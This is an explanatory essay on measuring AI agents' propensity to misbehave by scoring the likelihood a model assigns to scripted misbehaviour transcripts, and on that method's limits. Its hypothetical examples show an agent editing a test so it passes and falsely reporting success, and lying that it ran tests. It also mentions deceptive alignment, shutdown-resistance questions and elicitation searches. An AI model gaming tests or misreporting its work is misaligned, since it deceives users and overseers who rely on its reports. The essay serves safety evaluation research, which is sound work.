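# Scoring a language model by the likelihood it gives to a scripted misbehaviour transcript

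## Background: agents, transcripts and token probabilities

An AI agent is a language model running in a loop. The model writes an action, such as a message or a command, receives a reply from outside the model, and writes again. People who test agents for safety want to know how often one will sabotage its task or deceive its user. A quick way to get a number is to write a transcript in which an agent misbehaves, feed it to the model under test, and compute the probability that the model gives to the agent's part of the text. This probability, called the *script likelihood*, can be computed without waiting for the model to misbehave. Whether it measures how prone the model is to misbehave depends on what language models compute and how agents get into the situations where they act.

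### From a text to a probability

A language model reads text as a sequence of *tokens*, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Given the tokens so far, it outputs a probability for every token that could come next. Jurafsky and Martin's textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (2026) illustrates this with the opening "So long and thanks for" and a toy vocabulary of four words. The network gives each word a raw score, called a logit: 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that". The softmax function then exponentiates each score and divides the result by the sum of all four exponentials, which gives probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. Softmax never outputs an exact zero, so every text, however strange, has a positive probability under the model.

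To generate text, a program picks one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text. This is called *sampling*. Many systems first adjust the probabilities by dividing the logits by a number called the temperature before applying the softmax. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 raises the probability of "all" from 0.44 to 0.59, and lowering it to 0.1 raises the probability to 0.95. So the probability a researcher measures at the usual temperature of 1 can differ from the probability that a product writes the token.

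In the textbook's illustration, once "all" is in the text, the next word is "the" with probability 0.77. The probability that the model continues with "all the" is therefore 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34. By the same rule, called the chain rule of probability, the probability of a text of any length is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed given everything before it.

Products of numbers below one shrink quickly. A text of 1,100 tokens, each with a probability of one half, has a probability of about 10⁻³³¹. Ordinary double-precision arithmetic cannot hold a positive number that small, and a computer would round it to zero. Researchers therefore take logarithms, which turn the product into a sum:

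$$\log(p_1 p_2 \cdots p_n) = \log p_1 + \log p_2 + \cdots + \log p_n$$

Log-probabilities are never positive, and a value closer to zero means a more probable text. For "all the", the sum is −0.82 − 0.26 = −1.08. For a text of 1,100 tokens that each contribute about −0.69, the total is a manageable −762.

The unit of a log-probability depends on the base of the logarithm. With natural logarithms, whose base is e ≈ 2.718, the unit is the *nat*. *Beyond Representational Similarity* (2026), a paper on detecting plagiarism, reports its token scores in nats. A difference of one nat is a factor of 2.718 in probability, and 2.3 nats is a factor of ten. A transcript can gain many nats and still be very improbable. If a new prompt raises a transcript's log-probability from −60 to −50 nats, the transcript becomes about 22,000 times as probable, but its probability is still only about 2 in 10²².

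Calculating these probabilities takes little computing when the text already exists. *Self-Improving In-Context Learning* (2026) explains that one pass of a complete text through the network yields the log-probability of every token in it. Generating a text of the same length takes a separate prediction for each token in turn, because each prediction depends on the tokens generated before it.

### The agent loop

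Suppose a user asks an agent to make a program pass its tests. The *history*, which is all the text the model is given, begins with that request. The model writes its first *action*, a command that runs the tests. The *environment*, here a computer with a file system, executes the command and returns an *observation*, in this case that one of forty tests failed. The software around the model appends the action and the observation to the history and calls the model again on the longer text. The next action might open the faulty source file or delete the failing test. The loop continues until the agent declares the work finished or reaches a step limit. The complete sequence of actions and observations is called a *trajectory*.

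Instead of a computer, the environment can be a web service, a person typing replies, or a second language model that plays either of these. Agents also vary in design. In *PropensityBench*, a benchmark for risky choices by agents, Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues (2025) call the ReAct design seminal. In ReAct, the model alternates between written reasoning and actions so that it can revise its plan as replies come in.

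The network processes the whole history as one long text and can assign a probability to any token in it, including those in the observations. But the model samples only the actions from its distribution, while the observations come from outside it, such as text printed by the file system.

A trajectory can be a *rollout* or a *script*. In a rollout, the model writes the actions and a live environment responds to them. In a script, a person or another model writes the entire trajectory in advance, including the environment's responses. An evaluator who wants a transcript of sabotage can get a script within hours, but a rollout contains sabotage only if the model commits it.

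### Teacher forcing and sampling

Scoring a script means showing a model a text it did not write and measuring the probability it assigns to each next token. The technique comes from training. Williams and Zipser (1989), in *A Learning Algorithm for Continually Running Fully Recurrent Neural Networks*, worked on networks that carry a state forward from one time step to the next. The output at one step can feed into the computation at the next, so an early mistake spoils what follows. To avoid this, the network's output is replaced with the correct value wherever one exists, which Williams and Zipser called *teacher forcing*. They named an existing practice, since they describe it as already in frequent use in the passage reproduced in Machine Learning Mastery's *What is Teacher Forcing for Recurrent Neural Networks?*

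In that tutorial's example, a sentence should begin with "Mary", but the model in training produces "a". If the trainer fed "a" back in, the model would continue from the wrong word, and the trainer would keep penalising it for every word after that. Under teacher forcing, the trainer records the error and replaces "a" with "Mary" before asking for the second word. *Soft Teacher Forcing* (2026) calls teacher forcing the implicit standard for language models built on the transformer, the network design behind most current systems.

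Evaluators use the same procedure without training the model. *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) describes the usual form, in which the evaluator joins a question to an answer chosen beforehand, runs the model once over the whole text, and reads its predictions at each position of the answer. The model's prediction for the fifth token has no effect on its prediction for the sixth, which is always based on the fixed text. In sampling, by contrast, each token the model produces becomes part of the input for the next. *Tight Sample Complexity of Transformers* (2026) makes the same distinction between training, which checks predictions on correct prefixes, and end-to-end evaluation, which runs the model on prefixes it generated itself.

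A network's internal states can differ depending on whether it is reading real data or its own output. Lamb, Goyal and colleagues (2016), in *Professor Forcing*, plotted these states for recurrent networks in both conditions. For networks trained in the ordinary way, the states at step 500 fell into visibly separate regions. These networks were small by present standards, and the plots are two-dimensional projections, so the result is weak evidence of how large the gap is in a modern agent.

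This mismatch can also show up in rankings of models. *Adapting Small Language Models to Romanized Nepali* (2026) compared four models by the probability each gave to a human-written response under teacher forcing, and by how closely each model's own output matched that response. Likelihood separated every pair of models, but output overlap failed to separate the pair with the largest likelihood gap among the small models. Four models and one test set are weak evidence, and overlap is a noisy measure because many good answers share few words with the reference. Still, the mechanism behind the mismatch is general, since a model can give a text a comparatively high probability and never write it.

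In reinforcement learning, the study of systems that learn by acting, a *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. An agent's policy is the model together with its sampling settings. Histories that the agent reaches by its own actions are *on-policy*, and histories that come from another source, such as a script, are *off-policy*. For example, suppose a woman always drives to work by the back roads. The junctions on her route are on-policy because her own turns brought her to them. If a colleague drives her to a motorway interchange she has never used and asks which exit she would take, the situation is off-policy because the colleague's choices put her there. She may answer confidently, but you can't tell from her answer how often she takes the motorway.

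### Capability, propensity and rare behaviour

Evaluators distinguish a model's *capability*, what it can do, from its *propensity*, what it tends to do when several actions are open to it. A model that writes a convincing sabotage transcript on request has shown a capability, but that alone is not evidence that it would sabotage anything during ordinary work.

Sehwag and colleagues built their benchmark around this distinction. In each scenario the agent has two tools that would complete the same task, one safe and one harmful, so its choice between them reflects inclination more than skill. The scenario explicitly warns the agent against the harmful tool. Calls to the safe tool return errors, and messages about deadlines or scarce resources add pressure. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025, scored 79.0% for misaligned choices under pressure. The score of OpenAI's o4-mini rose from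 15.8% to 59.3% when the researchers gave the harmful tool an innocuous name but left its function and the warnings unchanged. Propensity is therefore always relative to a setting, and a score is hard to interpret without knowing that setting.

Evaluators intend the script likelihood to measure propensity. It stands in for the *behaviour rate*, which is the probability that a rollout from a given starting task shows the misbehaviour in any form. The obvious way to estimate a behaviour rate is to run the agent many times and count how often it misbehaves. Counting works well for rates like those in *PropensityBench*, whose scenarios are designed to provoke bad choices. In everyday use, serious misbehaviour may be far rarer and still matter because models are used so often. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) note in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that evaluation sets typically hold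 hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day.

Say that an agent sabotages one task in 100,000. If the tasks are independent, the chance of seeing at least one case in n tasks is

$$1 - (1 - p)^n, \qquad p = 10^{-5}$$

The chance of at least one act of sabotage is 0.3% in 300 tests, so an evaluator will almost certainly see none. In a million tasks the chance is above 99.99%, and a billion tasks would contain about ten thousand acts of sabotage.

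*Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), gives further reasons to care about such small probabilities. Some actions would be unacceptable even once. Events that are very rare in training can become common in deployment, because an adversary chooses the inputs or because the model has learned the wrong goal. A model might also behave well only when it detects signs that it is in training, which is called deceptive alignment. In ARC's experiments, the target events had probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, and each estimation method was limited to roughly 65,000 passes through the model. With that many passes, plain sampling would almost always have given an estimate of zero. However, ARC's events were single output tokens, and ARC says that the behaviours people worry about probably involve long stretches of generation or interaction with the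 outside world.

An evaluator can count zero misbehaviours whether the true rate is one in a hundred thousand or one in a billion, and the count usually stays at zero even when a change to the prompt makes the misbehaviour ten times as likely. Jones and colleagues note that a single output either shows the behaviour or doesn't, while the probability that a query produces it is continuous. In place of that probability, they used the probability of one specific harmful text, or of a keyword in it, for most of their misuse experiments, because computing it takes only a single pass. They acknowledge that the probability of a specific text may not reflect how likely the model is to give useful instructions in general.

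A continuous score can reveal differences between models that all fail a task. In an example from outside safety, *Interdomain Attention* (2026) tested two models on a phone book lookup task, and both had an accuracy of zero. Under teacher forcing, however, one model gave the correct answers a higher probability than the other did, by 0.51 to 2.90 nats on average depending on the setting, or a factor of 1.7 to 18. Evaluators would like to detect such differences in tests for sabotage and deception, where their counts are also mostly zero.

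Interpreting such a score as a probability requires care. *Recompute or Reuse?* (2026) used teacher forcing to compare two fixed answers to the same question, and normalised their scores to sum to one. The paper describes the result as a relative preference between those two answers, not a calibrated probability over all the answers the model might have given.

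## What the likelihood of a script measures

In a hypothetical example, a developer asks an agent to fix a bug that makes a test fail. In the script, the agent reads the test file, edits the test so that it always passes, runs it, and reports success. The environment replies after each of the first three actions, with the contents of the test file, a confirmation of the edit, and the passing test result. Each action is 100 tokens long, since it contains a short message as well as a command. The model under test gives these tokens an average log-probability of −0.5 nats, so the four actions together have a log-probability of −200 nats, or a probability of about 10⁻⁸⁷.

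The figure of 10⁻⁸⁷ is the likelihood the model gives to this particular script. It is not the agent's probability of cheating on this task, because the agent could cheat in many other words. It is usually not the probability that this transcript occurs in a real run either.

### Agent factors and environment factors

Fujikawa, Tamura and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Behavior Maps*, write the probability of a trajectory as a product of two kinds of factor. For a fixed task x, their formula becomes

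$$P(\tau \mid x) \;=\; \underbrace{\prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi(a_t \mid h_t)}_{\text{agent}} \;\times\; \underbrace{\prod_{t=1}^{T-1} E(o_t \mid h_t, a_t)}_{\text{environment}}$$

Here τ is the trajectory, T is the number of actions, aₜ is an action, oₜ is the environment's reply to it, and hₜ is the history before the action. The function π gives the probability that the agent writes the action, and E gives the probability that the environment returns the reply. The bug-fix script has four agent factors and three environment factors.

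The script likelihood L keeps the agent factors and drops the rest. An action is itself a sequence of tokens, w₁ to wₘ, so the logarithm of L is a sum over actions and over the tokens in each:

$$\log L(\tau) \;=\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} \sum_{j=1}^{m_t} \log p(w_{t,j} \mid h_t, w_{t,1}, \dots, w_{t,j-1})$$

The environment's replies are part of the history, so they influence the probability of every later action, but the sum doesn't include their own probabilities. Although the network could supply those too, adding them would make the score reflect both the agent's conduct and the model's skill at predicting what a file system prints.

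An evaluator who only wants to compare two agents on one script can drop the environment factors. As Fujikawa and colleagues point out, these factors are the same for both agents, so they cancel when you divide one probability by the other. If a second model gives the bug-fix script a log-likelihood of −193 nats, the script is about 1,100 times as probable under the second model as under the first, in any environment that can return the scripted replies.

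### The question it answers exactly

Researchers who study memorisation, a model's ability to reproduce passages from its training data, apply the same calculation to single texts. In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 1 13B the opening of a passage from *The Great Gatsby*. Using one teacher-forced pass and no sampling, they computed the probability that the model would continue with the exact words of the book. The probability was 0.1431, so the model would reproduce the passage about once in seven attempts.

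*Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (2024) also describes a slower way to approximate this probability, by prompting the model n times and counting the exact matches. A few hundred samples would be enough to check a value like 0.1431. Sampling can't check a value like 10⁻⁸⁷, so for a long script the exactness of the value depends on the chain rule alone.

The result also holds for agents if a playback device replaces the environment and returns the scripted replies in order, whatever the agent does. Every environment factor is then 1, leaving only the agent factors. In the bug-fix case, 10⁻⁸⁷ is the probability that the model, connected to this device, writes the four scripted actions token for token.

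Fixing the replies in advance can give a different result from selecting real runs in which those replies occurred. Suppose that in a simpler version of the task the agent edits the test in 1% of runs, after which the test always passes. In the other 99% it attempts an honest repair, which works 20% of the time. If a playback device always reports a pass, the agent still edits the test in 1% of runs, because it has already acted when the report arrives. The script likelihood corresponds to this 1%. If an evaluator instead collects real runs and keeps only those in which the test passed, about 4.8% of them will contain the edit.

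### What a real run adds

The probability of a transcript in a real run also includes the environment factors, any of which can be zero. Suppose the bug-fix script contains a guess at the contents of the test file, with one line wrong. The real file system will never return the scripted text, so the probability of the whole transcript in a real run is zero. The script likelihood is still 10⁻⁸⁷, because calculating it does not involve the file system.

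Small details can also matter, such as the running time that many test programs print. If ten timings are equally likely, a scripted reply containing one of them has a factor of 0.1, and the transcript's probability in a real run falls to about 10⁻⁸⁸. When a person types the replies, the factor for any exact wording is tiny and nobody knows its value. No factor can exceed 1, so the script likelihood is an upper limit on the probability of seeing the script in a real run, and it can be far above that probability.

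An author can avoid the zeros by carrying out the scripted actions in the real environment and pasting in its replies. Fujikawa and colleagues didn't have this problem because their reference trajectories came from agents that had actually run, so the environments had returned every reply at least once. A transcript written without running the environment may include replies that the environment could never return.

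### Four versions of the score

An evaluator can add up the tokens' log-probabilities in different ways. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* does this to score many choices of prefix and continuation from one query. Four of these ways are natural for a script. The value for the decisive token is based on an assumed probability of 0.02 for the word "tests" at the point where the edit command names a folder.

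| Version | Calculation | Bug-fix script |
|---|---|---|
| Total log-probability | Sum over all 400 tokens | −200 nats |
| Mean per token | Total divided by 400 | −0.5 nats |
| Mean per action | Total divided by 4 | −50 nats |
| One decisive token | Logarithm of 0.02 | −3.9 nats |

Only the total is the logarithm of the probability that the model writes the whole script. That probability is very low for almost any text of this length, as *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) notes. The total also includes actions unrelated to the misbehaviour. For example, reading the test file contributes −50 of the −200 nats, though an honest agent would probably read it too. An evaluator can treat that action as part of the given history and score only the other three, which brings the total to −150 nats.

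The mean log-likelihood per token lets an evaluator compare scripts of different lengths, but it hides how improbable a long script is. It also depends on how a model divides text into tokens. If another model split the same four actions into 500 tokens and gave them the same total, its mean would be −0.4 instead of −0.5. That model would look more inclined to cheat, even though the script is equally probable under both.

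Per-token and total log-likelihoods are easy to confuse. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses a base model to score its own actions and those of the same model after further training by reinforcement learning. The mean scores were −10.25 nats for the base model's actions and −12.20 for the trained model's. The paper's text describes these as per-token values, but its formula adds up all the tokens in an action. The formula must be right, because guessing uniformly among 32,000 tokens would score about −10.4 nats per token, and a model does far better than that on its own writing.

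The keyword score that Jones and colleagues used for harmful instructions is a decisive-token version. They note that it gives higher probabilities than scoring the full answer, but assumes an attacker who can write the start of the model's reply. The 0.02 in the table similarly takes everything before the word "tests" as given, including the agent's choice to issue an edit command at that moment. So 0.02 is the probability that the agent names the test folder once it is already writing this command. The probability that it edits the test at all could be much lower or higher.

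### Choices that change the number

Two evaluators can score the same script with the same model and get different results, in part because they may count different tokens. Every action ends with a special token that marks the end of the agent's turn. If an evaluator leaves it out, the score is the probability that the agent's output begins with the scripted text, whatever comes after. Such a score can count honest reports as deceptive. A final report that says "the test now passes" and stops there misleads the user, but one that continues "because I changed the test" does not, and the score includes the probability of both.

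Most strings can be divided into tokens in more than one way, so the true probability that a model writes a given command is the sum of the probabilities of all its divisions. Fujikawa and colleagues score only the standard division and list this as a limitation. They also describe agents whose software blocks any token that would break the required command format. This raises the probability of the remaining tokens. If 10% of the probability at some position belongs to forbidden tokens, every permitted token becomes 1.11 times as probable. In their experiments, including the block in the scoring barely changed how models compared with one another.

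The software around the model also decides how much of the history the model sees, so the score describes the model and that software together. The standard set-up in Fujikawa and colleagues' experiments shows the model the opening observation and the last four steps, while other set-ups add a summary or retrieve older steps. The bug-fix script is short enough to fit in the standard set-up. In a script of forty actions, the edit to the test might no longer be in view when the model reaches the report of success, which could considerably change the probability of that report.

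Reasoning causes more trouble than any of these. If the script includes the reasoning that many agents write before each action, then the score is the probability of that exact reasoning followed by that exact action. With 300 tokens of reasoning before each action at the same average of −0.5 nats, the bug-fix total falls from −200 to −800. If the script leaves reasoning out, the score describes an agent that acts without thinking first, which may not be how anyone uses the model. What an evaluator usually wants is the probability of the action after whatever reasoning the model happens to write:

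$$\pi(a \mid h) \;=\; \sum_{r} p(r \mid h)\, p(a \mid h, r)$$

The sum runs over every possible chain of reasoning r, so a single pass cannot compute it. An evaluator can estimate it at one step by having the model write several chains, scoring the scripted action after each, and averaging the probabilities. The model must then generate text, which removes part of the method's original appeal. The average can also be unreliable if the action is likely only after rare chains of reasoning that the sample misses.

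Zhu and colleagues' scores of −10.25 and −12.20 cover only the actions, but in the same analysis they also counted the reasoning when they compared whole trajectories under the trained and base models. The trained agent's successful trajectories were more probable under the trained model than under the base model by about 228 nats, a factor of roughly 10⁹⁹. They take this as a sign that individually plausible actions can form a trajectory that the base model would almost never produce. That is plausible, but some of the 228 nats may come from the reasoning, which the per-action scores leave out.

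The likelihood of a script depends on the sampling settings, such as temperature. Suppose that at a temperature of 1 the next token is either "tests", with probability 0.02, or "src", with probability 0.98. At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of "tests" drops to about 0.0004. Tokens that were already the most probable become more so, and the likelihood of the whole script can therefore rise or fall. Rescaling the total can't correct for this, because the adjustment at each position depends on the probabilities of all the tokens that could have come next.

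Some sampling settings make a script impossible. Cooper and colleagues used top-k sampling with k = 40, which discards all but the 40 most probable tokens at each step. A script with one token in 41st place then has a probability of zero and a log-probability of minus infinity. The *Great Gatsby* passage also has a probability of zero under greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token, because the model's greedy continuation differs slightly from the book. An evaluator therefore has to choose whether to measure the model itself, using the unmodified distribution at temperature 1, or what users of a particular product will see, using that product's settings.

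### Who can compute it in 2026

Outside evaluators often cannot get log-probabilities for the leading commercial models. OpenAI's developer guide *Using GPT-6* says to remove the log-probability settings from any request in which the model reasons before it answers. GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna can run without reasoning, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol cannot, so the settings are unavailable for those two. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, a guide to sending Claude models requests in OpenAI's format, lists the same settings as "Ignored".

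Even where these settings work, they may not be enough, because an interface can return log-probabilities for text the model has just generated without returning them for text the evaluator supplies, such as a script. For this reason, Fujikawa and colleagues studied only open-weight models, which researchers can download and run themselves. Jones and colleagues scored Claude models, but most of those researchers worked at Anthropic. An outside evaluator would generally need the developer's cooperation to score a closed model.

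### A measurement or a target

The score has two uses, with different requirements. To use it as a measurement, the evaluator keeps the script and the task fixed and changes the model, for example to see whether safety training made the script less probable. For this comparison to be informative about propensity, a model with a lower score should also misbehave less often when it runs.

When the likelihood is an optimisation target, the evaluator keeps the model and the script fixed and changes the input to raise the score. In *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) use the term "string elicitation" for the single-response form of this, in which the search is for a prompt that makes a given response as probable as possible. A search algorithm can rank a prompt that scores −190 nats above one that scores −200, although the agent would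 in practice never write the script under either. An evaluator who has the model's parameters can also compute the score's gradient, which indicates how to adjust a numerical input to raise the score.

A score can be a useful search target even if it is a poor measurement. If the search finds a prompt that makes the agent cheat, the evaluator can confirm this by running the agent, and it no longer matters how well the score tracked the behaviour during the search. However, the final score should not be used to measure the agent's ordinary propensity to cheat, because the evaluator chose the prompt for its high score and users may never write anything like it.

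### What exists and what is only a proposal

A brief search of preprints found no published evaluation whose main result is the likelihood of a hand-written sabotage script, though one may exist. In the closest work on misbehaviour, Jones and colleagues scored shorter text, using multiple-choice questions about seeking power, resisting shutdown and copying the model's own files elsewhere. Each question described a scenario with two possible actions, and the score was the probability that the model chose the misaligned one. The model did not carry out any actions or receive responses from an environment. They caution that such answers might not reflect what a model does when it can respond freely.

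Other researchers have scored complete agent trajectories. Fujikawa and colleagues use the scores to map agents by how similarly they behave, and Zhu and colleagues use them to study the effects of training. Neither set of trajectories consists of scripted sabotage. Li and colleagues use search to maximise the likelihood of chosen texts, including harmful ones, but only for a single prompt and response.

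*Eliciting Behaviors in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2025), which extends the search to longer conversations, counts an attempt as successful when the conversation satisfies a written rubric. It reports the success rate and the number of queries used. Its definition of success doesn't depend on the model's probability of writing any particular conversation. Each part of the sabotage-script score has a precedent, but using the whole score to measure how prone an agent is to misbehave is still a proposal.

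## One script and the many ways to misbehave

The bug-fix script covers one way of cheating, editing the test and reporting success. An agent equally inclined to cheat could instead delete the test, or make the program print the expected answer without calculating it. It could edit the test through a different tool, or run the tests before reading them. It could also try an honest fix first and cheat only if that fails, or end with a different lie, such as claiming the test was out of date.

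When a model only answers a question, most variants of a misbehaviour are paraphrases. An agent can vary its actions as well as its wording. To measure how often the agent cheats, an evaluator has to count every variant, but the script's likelihood covers only one.

### From one transcript to a rate

ARC frames its estimation problem as finding the probability that a model's output has a yes-or-no property that a program can check. For an agent, the output is a whole trajectory, and the check is the work of a *judge*, a program or language model that decides from a written rubric whether the trajectory shows the misbehaviour. The behaviour rate is then a sum over every trajectory the judge would count:

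$$R(x) \;=\; \sum_{\tau:\, J(\tau)=1} P(\tau \mid x)$$

Here J(τ) is 1 if the judge counts trajectory τ and 0 if it doesn't, and P includes the environment factors. Anthropic estimates a quantity of this kind with Bloom, its tool for generating behavioural tests. A judge scores each rollout for the presence of a behaviour, regardless of which words or tools the agent used, and the reported rate is the share of rollouts that score at least 7 out of 10. Anthropic published such rates for 16 models and four behaviours, including sabotage during a long task.

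Suppose the bug-fix agent cheats in 3 of every 100 runs, and the file system returns exactly the scripted replies, so that every environment factor is 1. The script still has a probability of about 10⁻⁸⁷, so nearly all of the 3% must come from other cheating trajectories. If each were as probable as the script, there would be about 2 × 10⁸⁵ of them. Over 400 tokens, that many trajectories requires an average of only 1.63 equally probable options per token, because 1.63⁴⁰⁰ is about 10⁸⁵.

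*BLOOM-WILT*, a project that extends Bloom, compared token probabilities with misbehaviour in Qwen3.5-4B, a small open-weight model. A judge rated how strongly each conversation showed the misbehaviour. Making several attempts at each scenario and keeping the worst gave an average rating of 51.0% for encouraging self-harm. Using the same amount of computing to revise the tester's messages between attempts gave an average of 66.2%. The geometric mean token probability was nearly the same for both methods, at 27.5% and 27.6% respectively. The model wrote these replies itself, so the comparison does not test fixed scripts, but it does show that the amount of misbehaviour can change a good deal while the average token probability hardly changes.

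### A valid bound, and a very loose one

If the judge would count the script, the script's probability in a real run is one term of the sum that makes up the behaviour rate. The other terms can't be negative, so

$$P(\text{script} \mid x) \;\le\; R(x)$$

This holds for any model and any task, but only for the probability in a real run. The script likelihood leaves out the environment factors, so it can be higher than the behaviour rate.

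Even where the script's likelihood is a valid lower bound on the rate of cheating, a value of 10⁻⁸⁷ is compatible with an agent that cheats in half its runs, in 3% of them, or once in a billion. An evaluator who wants reassurance needs an upper bound instead. If the true rate were 3%, a hundred rollouts would have a 95% chance of showing at least one case of cheating, while an evaluator who only scored the script would have no sign of the problem.

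Writing more scripts barely helps. Adding the probabilities of different scripts still gives a valid lower bound, but a million scripts as probable as the original would only raise it from 10⁻⁸⁷ to 10⁻⁸¹.

The bound is informative when the misbehaviour is short. Suppose an agent hasn't run the tests, a user asks whether it did, and the model gives the complete reply "Yes" a probability of 2%. Then the agent lies in at least 2% of such cases. It may lie more often, since "Yes, all of them" is also a lie, but 2% is already enough to act on.

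### How a ranking can reverse

An evaluator might accept that the score is far too low as an estimate and still hope to use it for ranking models. To see when that works, split the script's probability into the probability that the agent misbehaves at all and the probability that, when it does, it produces this script:

$$\log P(\text{script}) \;=\; \log R \;+\; \log P(\text{script} \mid \text{misbehaviour})$$

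For the bug-fix agent, log R is log 0.03, or −3.5 nats. The total is −200 nats, so the other −196.5 come from the last term, which depends on how the agent cheats and the words it uses. Ranking models by script likelihood ranks them by behaviour rate only if that term is about the same for every model.

The table gives a made-up case in which it isn't. Two models attempt the bug-fix task, and each entry is the share of all runs in which the model cheats in that way.

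| Way of cheating | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Edits the test, as in the script | 0.90% | 0.20% |
| Deletes the test | 0.05% | 1.00% |
| Makes the program print the expected answer | 0.05% | 1.20% |
| Tries an honest repair, then edits the test | 0.00% | 0.60% |
| All cheating | 1.00% | 3.00% |

If either model, once it cheats in the scripted way, writes the script's exact words with probability 10⁻⁸⁴, then the script has probability 9 × 10⁻⁸⁷ under model A and 2 × 10⁻⁸⁷ under model B. Model A gives the script 4.5 times as much probability as model B does, but cheats a third as often overall.

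The example is an ordinary case in which Model A has one habitual way of cheating and the script's author happened to pick it. Differences in writing style could produce the same reversal. Over 400 tokens, they can easily outweigh a threefold difference in behaviour rate, which contributes only 1.1 nats.

Comparing a single model before and after safety training can also mislead. If the training only penalises editing tests, the model may learn to delete them instead. The likelihood of a script in which the agent edits tests would then fall sharply, even though the model misbehaves as often as before.

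Checking whether the last term is similar for two models would require a sample of each model's misbehaviour. An evaluator who collects these samples by running the agents also measures how often each model misbehaves.

### One answer, one keyword, or many samples

Jones and colleagues faced a version of this problem with single replies. They define a query's *elicitation probability* as the chance that a sampled reply to it shows some behaviour. They wanted to test a model on a few hundred queries and forecast the highest elicitation probability among tens of thousands. For the misuse experiments, they chose 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances and had a language model write 100,000 queries asking for instructions for each. They used three stand-ins for the probability of a useful answer.

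| What they measured | Cost | Trade-off |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of one specific harmful answer | One pass | May not reflect how likely useful instructions are |
| Probability of a revealing keyword, given the answer's earlier words | One pass | Gives higher values, but assumes an attacker can write the start of the reply |
| Share of sampled answers with the keyword anywhere | Many generated answers | Closer to the real target, but expensive |

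The first measure is so strict that reversing the order of two ingredients makes a different answer.

The forecasting method starts with the ten highest elicitation probabilities in the small test. It converts each probability p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises with p. According to extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, the highest scores in a large sample often grow linearly with the logarithm of the number of queries. The method fits this line and extends it to the larger number of queries.

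On specific answers, the forecasts of the highest probability were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50. This error is small relative to the range of the plotted probabilities, which runs from 1 down to 10⁻⁴⁰. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, was off by 2.4 orders of magnitude.

They then ran a smaller experiment with repeated sampling on Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model. It covered 10,000 queries and included only substances for which none of 100 test queries had an elicitation probability of 0.5 or more. They sampled 100 answers per query and counted those that contained the keyword. If fewer than ten queries for a substance had produced the keyword, they sampled 500 answers per query. Sampling 100 answers for each of 10,000 queries requires generating a million answers, while scoring one specific answer per query takes 10,000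 passes.

These forecasts were off by 0.17 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of about 1.5. The error is smaller partly because the range is narrower. With 100 samples, the smallest rate above zero is 1%, which leaves much less room for error than a scale that reaches 10⁻⁴⁰. The forecasts were also correct in 75% of cases about whether the highest elicitation probability would exceed 0.5.

The sampling experiment is good evidence that the forecasting method works for behaviour that can be worded in different ways, as well as for fixed strings. It is weaker evidence about script likelihoods, because it didn't test whether queries that make one specific answer more probable also produce more harmful answers overall. Sampling for a keyword is also imperfect, because an answer can mention the word and still be useless.

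The multiple-choice questions that Jones and colleagues used for misaligned actions avoid the problem of variants. For these questions, they had a language model generate 100,000 system prompts instead of writing attacks. System prompts are the standing instructions a developer gives a model, and these were for assistants with various personalities in fields such as sales and medicine. They then asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet the questions under these prompts. A self-preservation question might be whether to make a change that would temporarily shut the model down.

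Their forecasts of the highest probability of a misaligned choice were off by 0.05 on average. In the harder cases, where no system prompt in the small test had raised the probability above 0.5, the average error was 0.14.

When a question has only two options, the probability a model gives to the misaligned option equals its rate of misbehaviour on that question, because there is no other way to choose that option. This does not hold for an agent with a command line, which has no fixed list of options.

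### Replacing the script with a distribution

A lower bound can be much tighter if it covers a range of misbehaving trajectories. Let q be a probability distribution over trajectories that the judge would count as misbehaviour. Here q is called a *proposal distribution* because an evaluator draws trajectories from it instead of from the model under test.

For any trajectory that the judge counts, its probability under the tested model is the behaviour rate times its share of the misbehaviour, P(τ) = R · P(τ | misbehaviour). Taking logarithms and subtracting log q(τ) gives

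$$\log P(\tau) - \log q(\tau) \;=\; \log R \;-\; \log \frac{q(\tau)}{P(\tau \mid \text{misbehaviour})}$$

Now average both sides over trajectories drawn from q. The average of the last term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two are identical. Therefore

$$\mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim q}\big[\log P(\tau) - \log q(\tau)\big] \;\le\; \log R$$

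With a single script, q has one member, so q(τ) = 1, log q(τ) = 0, and the left side is the log-probability of the script. With more members, each has a smaller probability under q, so −log q(τ) is positive and raises the bound.

Suppose a misbehaviour can take only three forms, with probabilities of 0.6%, 1.2% and 1.2%, so the behaviour rate is 3%. A script of the rarest form gives a bound of 0.6%. A proposal that draws all three forms equally often gives a bound of 2.86%. If the proposal draws them in the same proportions as the model, 20%, 40% and 40%, the bound is exactly 3%.

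In the bug-fix case, the proposal would have to cover about 10⁸⁵ trajectories. Nobody can write that many scripts, but a second language model can represent a distribution over them. The evaluator has the second model generate a manageable number of cheating trajectories, scores each under both models by teacher forcing, and averages the differences between the two scores. If the second model acts in the same live environment as the tested agent, the environment factors in P and q are equal and cancel, so the evaluator only needs to score the agents' own tokens.

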